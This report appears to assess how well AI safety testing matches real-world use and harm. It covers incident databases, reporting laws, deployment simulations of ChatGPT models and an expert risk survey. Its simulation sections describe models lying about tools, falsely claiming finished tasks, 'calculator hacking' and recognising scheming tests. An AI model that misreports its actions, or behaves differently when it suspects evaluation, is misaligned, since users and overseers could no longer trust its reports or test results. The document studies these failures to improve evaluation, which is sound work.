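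This is encouraging but weak evidence. The experts seem to have been the researchers themselves, who already knew what had happened. A statistical method applied to the state's reports put the nearest turning points at December 2021 and August 2023, so the experts' dates were about six months and two months late. The experts also identified when companies expanded or withdrew, not when the cars became more or less safe, as the paper acknowledges. A fairer test would be to give outside experts the records for an industry they know, hide the official figures and see what they conclude.

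For deepfakes, there are no official figures to check against. The researchers estimated use from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for press attention, they found a lasting rise beginning in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they varied their statistical settings, but stars are a poor measure of use because many scammers probably use commercial apps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also estimates trends in harm and exposure separately, using chatbots and self-harm as its example. This seems the right approach, though poor exposure estimates would make its results unreliable.

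### Harms that never become a record

The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so it can't capture harms such as job losses, which build up across many events and give journalists no single event to write about. This is probably the main reason socioeconomic and environmental harms have only 24 incidents. That is about a sixtieth of the number for all other harms combined, but the incident count doesn't measure how important these harms are.

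Other harms stay private. A job applicant rejected by a biased program usually won't find out why. The Australian patient learned what the AI had written about her, but many people never read their medical records. Stanford HAI describes a study of over 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of the companion chatbot Replika. The study found harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, most of which would never have made the news. Slow harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, are even harder to record because they have no clear date.

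Language and location also affect which harms are recorded. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor works in many languages, but it only records harms that a news outlet has covered. A farmer who loses a crop to bad chatbot advice in a region with few reporters is unlikely to appear in either.

Companies know about some failures that journalists miss, but they rarely describe them in public. Chincholikar and Chawla took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's filings to the financial regulator over the next 12 months:

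| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence of it | 3 |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language covered both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few specific disclosures tended to follow large losses or legal action, such as a $304 million loss at the property company Zillow and a $478 million loss at General Motors' Cruise.

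Companies weren't necessarily breaking any rules, since US law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and a single chatbot failure rarely has much effect on the finances of a company like Alphabet. The study shows that an outsider can't use company filings to fill the gaps in incident databases, but it can't show how many incidents the databases miss, because it began with incidents already in one.

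Company filings also omit some types of harm more than others. Allmendinger and colleagues applied a looser standard to 1,901 incidents, checking only whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at all around the time of the incident. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings before and after didn't mention that type of risk. An auditor who relied on filings would therefore miss most harms to society, which are already the hardest to count.

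### What companies must report

Laws that require reports could fill some of these gaps. The main rules in the EU, California and New York differ mostly in how bad an incident has to be:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and medical devices | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, sooner for the worst cases |
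| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Their developers | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above the same size | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

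Not all of these rules apply yet. Santoro expected EU reporting for high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed most duties for those systems to December 2027 or later. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The reporting threshold in New York and California is very high. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control over a model, or theft of one, that leads to death or injury. California's definition is similar but also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

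Nearly everything in the incident databases would fall below this threshold. A deepfake scam that takes a pensioner's savings wouldn't count, and neither would a false medical record or a biased hiring program. Even a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged probably wouldn't count, because only one person died and the developer hadn't lost control of the model.

The EU's threshold is lower, since one death can be enough. A suicide linked to one of the largest models might be reportable if the developer accepts that the model contributed to it. But most near misses and smaller financial losses would still go unreported, as would many harms from apps that are neither high-risk nor made by a leading developer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in future may not have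 to be reported. Companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose about incidents below the thresholds.

Researchers may not see the mandatory reports either. EU reports go to authorities, not the public, and New York exempts its reports from public-records law. California also keeps individual reports confidential. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year, but this could be very short because the reporting thresholds are so high.

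California's rules for self-driving cars are far more useful for measuring risk because they cover minor collisions as well as deadly ones and require companies to report how far the cars drove. A similar rule for chatbots would cover lesser harms and require developers to report how many conversations of each kind their models have.

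## What usage records and simulated deployments show

Developers know how many conversations their chatbots have and roughly what people talk about. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these figures, which give outsiders a partial measure of exposure. OpenAI also simulates deployment to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Both kinds of evidence are much better for common failures than for rare ones.

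### What people use chatbots for

In 2025, economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard published a study of ChatGPT use. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of their paper, reports that they sampled 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that the share of use outside work grew from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025.

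The same three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media, which had reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI's first-quarter update (2026) listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks, and a mistake there can end up in a patient's record.

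These figures leave out many users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals usually manage. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some figures, such as usage by language, also count only people over 18, even though teenagers who confide in a chatbot are among the users a safety tester would most want to know about.

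In the June edition of its *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by what they produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These shares cover Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. They exclude the coding agent Claude Code and the interface that other companies use to build Claude into their software.

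The June edition also shows that what people use AI for varies by day. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

The March edition by Anthropic (2026) covered only 5 to 12 February, so it couldn't have recorded that surge. Its sample contained 1 million conversations, according to PPC Land, but even a larger sample from the same week would have missed it. If a developer builds a realistic test set from one week in February, tax advice may make up a far smaller share of the tests than of actual use in April.

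The two companies' figures are also hard to compare because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose 90 people each have a 2-message conversation with a chatbot about a recipe, and 10 people each have a 50-message conversation about a divorce. The conversations about divorce make up 10% of all conversations but 74% of all messages. If long conversations are riskier, counting conversations will understate the exposure to risk.

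Neither company designed its categories for safety testing. "Guidance" could include both workout plans and drug doses, and an auditor needs to know how often each comes up. The published shares are therefore good for checking whether a test set has missed a whole area of use, but they don't give the exposure figure for a particular failure.

### What agents have the tools to do

Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat or Cowork involves 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A person has many more chances to notice a mistake over 13 exchanges than in a session with one prompt.

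In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 tools for AI agents that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to files, websites and other software. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse data, while others let it act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

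Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the 16 months, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use. This change probably makes the same underlying fault more dangerous, because an agent that can only analyse data may mislead its user but can't delete a database.

Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Stein judged each tool's stakes by how consequential decisions are in the occupation it supports. Financial transactions were an exception, where the number of tools that could do serious damage grew fast. The institute tried out this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities.

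The 90% figure is uncertain because Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used the tool, and had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools. The study also covers only public tools, so it misses those that a bank or hospital builds for itself. Programmers often download packages, so the figures may overstate the share of software work.

Public tools can give early warning of what AI products will soon be able to do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Testers could use data on public tools to decide which agent tasks to simulate next, as few agent benchmarks so far use a live system or real tools.

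### Weighting a test score by use

When exposure figures exist, an evaluator can combine them with test scores, as Yu and colleagues did for self-harm and sexual content. Their formula is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence, the share of real queries of a given kind, comes from WildChat, and the refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, the paper's four categories give these results:

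| Category | Refusal rate in tests | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content. The figures given earlier for sexual content, 84.8% and about 900 per 100,000, relied on that table. The appendix lists the rates correctly, and its results match its inputs, so 80.6% and 1,150 per 100,000 are the better figures.

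The number of unrefused requests here depends far more on how common each type of request is than on the choice of model. Of the 20 models in the appendix, DBRX Instruct did worst on self-harm, refusing only 27.8% of the test prompts, yet it would leave just 36 self-harm requests unrefused per 100,000 queries. Claude 3 Sonnet did best on sexual content, refusing 82.6% of the test prompts, but it would leave about 1,030 requests for sexual content unrefused per 100,000 queries.

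Refusal rates on test prompts may not carry over to ordinary requests, because benchmark prompts are often designed to be difficult or clearly harmful, while a real request may be vaguer, milder or part of a long story. A model could refuse nearly all the blatant requests and few of the subtle ones, or the reverse. The result also depends on whether "sexual content" means the same thing in the benchmark and in WildChat. If WildChat's 5.93% includes romance fiction that a model can properly write, many of the 1,150 aren't failures.

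OpenAI's figures suggest that this problem is large. The formula predicts that GPT-4o would fail to refuse about 2,965 sexual requests per 100,000 queries. Williams and colleagues graded real ChatGPT conversations with four newer models and found disallowed sexual content in 53 to 110 of every 100,000 replies. For self-harm, the formula predicts about 9 and the graders found 4 to 6. The newer models may be safer, and WildChat's users may differ from ChatGPT's, but improved safety alone probably doesn't explain why the gap is at least 27-fold for sexual content and about twofold for self-harm.

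Yu and colleagues describe WildChat as biased and don't claim precision. Their formula is useful for spotting differences of a hundredfold or more, but a developer shouldn't use it to choose between two risks whose estimates are within a factor of ten of each other.

To include severity as well, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service with 1,000 daily users:

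| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that try to get around the model's safeguards | 1% |
| Share of those that succeed, from a benchmark | 0.6% |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Typical court award | $31,591 |

Multiplying these gives about $14,000 a year. The paper gets $10,000 because it rounds each step to a power of ten, or close to one. The second row is a placeholder, because nobody knows what share of those attempts concern copyright.

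More importantly, the last row calculates an expected loss from a typical court award, $31,591, when it should use the average. Awards in the paper's data mostly range from about $345 to $2.9 million, and $31,591 is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. A few huge awards pull the average up. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is nearer $180,000 a year. An estimate of deployment risk can therefore be far too low if it uses the typical harm instead of the average.

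### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation deals with the gap between test prompts and ordinary ones by using ordinary ones. The method that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026 has five steps:

1. Choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
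3. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

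The comparison after release makes this more than another benchmark. If a developer forecasts that a failure will occur 20 times per 100,000 replies, other people can see whether the forecast was wrong and by how much.

The researchers tested the method on ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model did the grading.

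The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out company accounts, Temporary Chats, which some people may choose for the subjects they most want to keep private, and conversations with attached files, such as one where someone uploads a blood test and asks what it means. OpenAI's forecasts therefore apply to a large part of ChatGPT's use, but possibly not to the most sensitive part.

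The method also covers only one new reply per conversation. All earlier replies come from the older model, so the simulation can miss patterns that develop as a user and the new model adapt to each other. In early experiments, the researchers simulated several turns but found no meaningful improvement.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of failure for each of three models), the correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. The paper reports every rate for GPT-5.4, so the simulation can be compared with a simpler forecast that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the simpler forecast, and both were typically off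 by a factor of about 1.5.

OpenAI's researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this forecast of no change. It didn't. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 failures, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.657). A few of the results show why:

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
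| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as the previous model, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's record. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, but the rate more than doubled. An unexpected rise like this could matter a great deal for vulnerable users.

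In calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, but the next release will be a better test of that than their estimate.

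The simulation looks stronger when judged only on whether it predicts that a failure will become more or less common. For the 13 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%), compared with 7 times (54%) for OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

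Three of the older tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism. Those tests found no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7 of 10. It is fair to penalise a test that can't detect a change, but the simulation's three correct predictions about extremism involved differences of less than one case per 100,000 replies, so they may have been luck.

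The 1.5-times cut-off also favors the simulation over a forecast of no change, because that forecast is bound to do badly where the change was large. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 failures above the cut-off but only 3 of the 9 below it. Before a release, nobody knows which failures will change by a large amount.

The GPT-5.4 results deserve more weight than the others because the researchers registered their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They registered the first version in March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it in April after improving the method. Once they had seen the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their own method. This unusual openness also makes the disappointing results more credible.

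On this evidence, deployment simulation is useful in a test portfolio, mainly to warn of changes. Developers should be much more careful about using it to show that a failure is rare, because its largest errors for GPT-5.4 were underestimates.

### Conversations that don't look like tests

Replaying real conversations has another advantage, which is that a model is less likely to treat them as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a mix of real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests, and asked it to say which were evaluations:

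| Source | Share that GPT-5.2 classed as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also read the model's reasoning. The model explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Scores on the scheming tests may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves with users, but the simulation mostly avoids this problem.

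### Agents need a simulated world

A chatbot's next reply depends only on the conversation so far, but an agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers, and its next action depends on the results. A developer can't safely test an unreleased agent on live systems, because it might leak data or break something.

OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulating model had access to a record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at that point, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only network access.

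To measure how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the model simulating the tools had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when that model had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the two versions were indistinguishable.

This is a strong result for realism in one setting, but the researchers don't report how well forecasts for a new agent matched its later behaviour. They also chose tasks for which they had a complete copy of the code. No such copy exists for an agent that books flights or negotiates with another company's agent. As use shifts towards action tools, more of it therefore happens where simulation is hardest.

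### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat, a public dataset, instead. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

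The estimates were typically about 3 to 4 times too high or too low. For failures such as dishonesty, they were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't, as would usually be the case for an outsider. Across all the failures, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When Williams and colleagues compared three models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

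An outsider could use such estimates to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but they would be much less useful for deciding which of two models is safer. Estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would produce a given failure less often 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Errors were about 37 times larger for six failures that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have completed a task. Those six make up most of the failures behind the 3.6 figure, so the 37 must be a different kind of average, and it probably reflects a few very large errors. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

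Outsiders can use WildChat to compare different companies' models, which they can't do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973).

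Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as poor refusals and invented facts. They don't know whether this explanation is right or whether everyday chats can reveal which models are dangerous. If the score does depend largely on ordinary faults, an auditor who counts Petri as effort on severe risks would overstate how well a portfolio covers them. The judge may also be biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it also came from OpenAI.

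The accuracy figures apply only to OpenAI's models, because no other company has checked WildChat against its own private data. Other developers could run the same check without releasing any conversations, and doing so would make outside audits much more credible.

### What a clean sample can't rule out

Even a perfect simulation with a perfect grader can find only failures that occur in its sample. If each conversation has the same small chance of a failure, then:

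chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(sample size)

Suppose a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that it doesn't occur in a given conversation is 0.99997, so the chance that it doesn't occur in any of 100,000 conversations is 0.99997^100,000, or about 0.05. A sample of that size therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

The same sum works backwards. If an evaluator checks 100,000 conversations and finds no failures, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. For a service with a billion conversations a week, this still allows a great many failures:

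| Conversations checked, with no failures found | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 in a million | 2,300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

In practice the limit is higher, because someone also has to notice the failure. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They could therefore rule out only new failures that occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, nearly seven times the limit the simple formula gives for that sample size. Their evidence that the search works comes from one fairly common failure, calculator hacking,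 which it would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

False alarms add to the difficulty. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations and the grader wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, a sample of a million will contain about 100 false alarms for each real case. People can read 101 flagged conversations, but they couldn't read the roughly 101,000 that a sample of a billion would produce.

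Evaluators can find more rare failures by sampling more heavily from conversations where they expect them. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations, and 90% of cases come from the 1% of conversations that mention suicide. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 0.1 cases on average, while a sample of the same size from that 1% would contain about 9. The evaluator can then multiply the rate in that group by 1% to find the group's contribution to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions. It works only if someone already knows which conversations are risky, and it would miss the other 10% of cases.

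No realistic sample is large enough to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Suppose a developer wants to show that its service will cause a failure that could kill thousands of people less than once in ten years. A service with a billion conversations a week will have about 520 billion in that time. By the same formula, the developer would need to check about 1.6 trillion conversations without finding a case, which is three times as many as the service would have.

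Even a larger sample of old conversations wouldn't include people who start using a new model for an attack because it can do something its predecessor couldn't, or show what happens when the developer gives the model a new tool. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help, even if nobody in the sample did.

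## What experts expect from harms not yet seen

An auditor who used only records of use and harm would have to call all testing for catastrophes that haven't happened excessive. The recorded burden of such a catastrophe is zero, so the ratio of testing effort to burden is infinite. Without past cases like those pandemic planners use, an auditor has to rely mostly on expert judgement.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

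*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study. In a Delphi study, the same people answer a survey several times, and they can change their answers after seeing what the others said and why. They answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with someone famous.

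The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

The 24 risks come from the same taxonomy as the MIT incident tracker. They range from biased decisions to environmental damage and AI-designed weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity:

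| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy.

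Each expert did this twice for the five years to late 2030. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for some of the highest-rated risks:

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
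|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |

(The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.)

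"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI itself. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the four in the table and a fifth, inequality and unemployment, at 11%. No risk fell below 5%.

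### A different list from the incident records

The AI Incident Database and *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents drawn from news reports, sort cases into the same categories. Their top five can therefore go beside the five risks that the experts gave the highest average severity:

| Experts' average severity, out of 5 | AI Incident Database, incidents | *RiskNet*, share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
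| Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Unreliable or incapable systems (253) | Unreliable or incapable systems (20%) |
| Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Fraud and scams (193) | Weapons and cyberattacks (18%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Discrimination (115) | Fraud and scams (12%) |
| Power centralisation (3.47) | False information (105) | False information (11%) |
| False information (3.44) | Disinformation and surveillance (84) | Security holes in AI systems (9%) |

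Only false information appears in all three columns. The columns differ partly because the categories are different kinds of things. A dangerous capability is something a model could do, so it may not appear as an incident until somebody uses it. Competitive dynamics are a cause of harm, and a journalist would report the resulting crash or leak rather than the competition behind it.

The two incident collections also differ from each other on weapons and cyberattacks, a category that ranks second in one and outside the top five in the other. The category includes autonomous weapons, so reports from wars may explain some of the gap. An auditor who used only one collection could easily misjudge how much harm was already visible.

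As with the tracker's severity ratings, risks with the same average expert rating can differ enormously in burden. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm and one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic both average 3 out of 5. But the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, compared with at most $100 million for the first.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The study's definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, so the 21% estimate is not the chance of a million deaths alone. The financial threshold is much lower. US regulators usually value preventing one death at $10 million or more, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 10,000 deaths at most, or one hundredth of the threshold for deaths.

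Some losses could reach the threshold for catastrophic harm without being what most people would call a catastrophe. PPC Land quotes an expert from the study who counted the lost wages of 200 graphic designers as harm, even if everyone else benefits from AI. By that method, two million people each losing a year's wages of $50,000 would reach the threshold. Other experts may have had in mind a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in", which also count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

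How the team recruited its experts may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it, and the experts rated the risks they had chosen to work on.

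A separate question partly avoids the second problem. It let all the experts choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, so the worry isn't confined to specialists, though most experts didn't share it as a top concern. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity.

After three rounds of discussion, experts' typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows the uncertainty in the average rather than the spread of opinion. An average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth of them were certain and the rest saw no risk.

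Experts on a subject also tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap is partly due to definitions, since one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

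No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, which is a good reason not to dismiss the panel as alarmist. But a forecaster who correctly predicts what a model will be able to do may still misjudge how many people it will harm.

The researchers describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. But they also compare the figures with safety rules for dams, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. That comparison seems too strong, because dam engineers can check their estimates against a long history of dams.

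Vasco Grilo raised another problem in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the study. He asked whether the experts' probabilities would change much if the question covered all causes, not just AI. If they wouldn't, the experts may partly have been rating how dangerous the world is in general. An audit of AI testing needs an estimate of the risk AI adds, which the study doesn't isolate.

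Finally, the probabilities can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because a single disaster could belong to several categories. For example, a race between companies could lead one of them to release a model that criminals then use to shut down a power grid. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but overlapping risks aren't independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the figures.

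According to the same press release, the team will next examine whether companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. That would be a kind of audit that uses concern instead of burden. The study is good evidence about which unseen harms such an audit should include, but its percentages are too loosely defined to use as estimates of burden.

### Cyberattacks: the tests came first

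Developers were already testing whether their models could hack when incident databases contained few AI-aided cyberattacks. In an earlier version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed 329 of 426 incidents involving malicious actors as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and described very few of the recent ones as cyberattacks. An auditor with only those records might have advised developers to cut their cyber tests and spend more on testing for fraud.

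On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Experts had by then seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but not yet a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-aided campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Even specialist agencies seem to have needed weeks or months to recognise the change.

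This is a fairly strong argument for testing before harm occurs, because a developer that had waited for clear evidence of attacks would have started work on its tests while the attacks were already happening.

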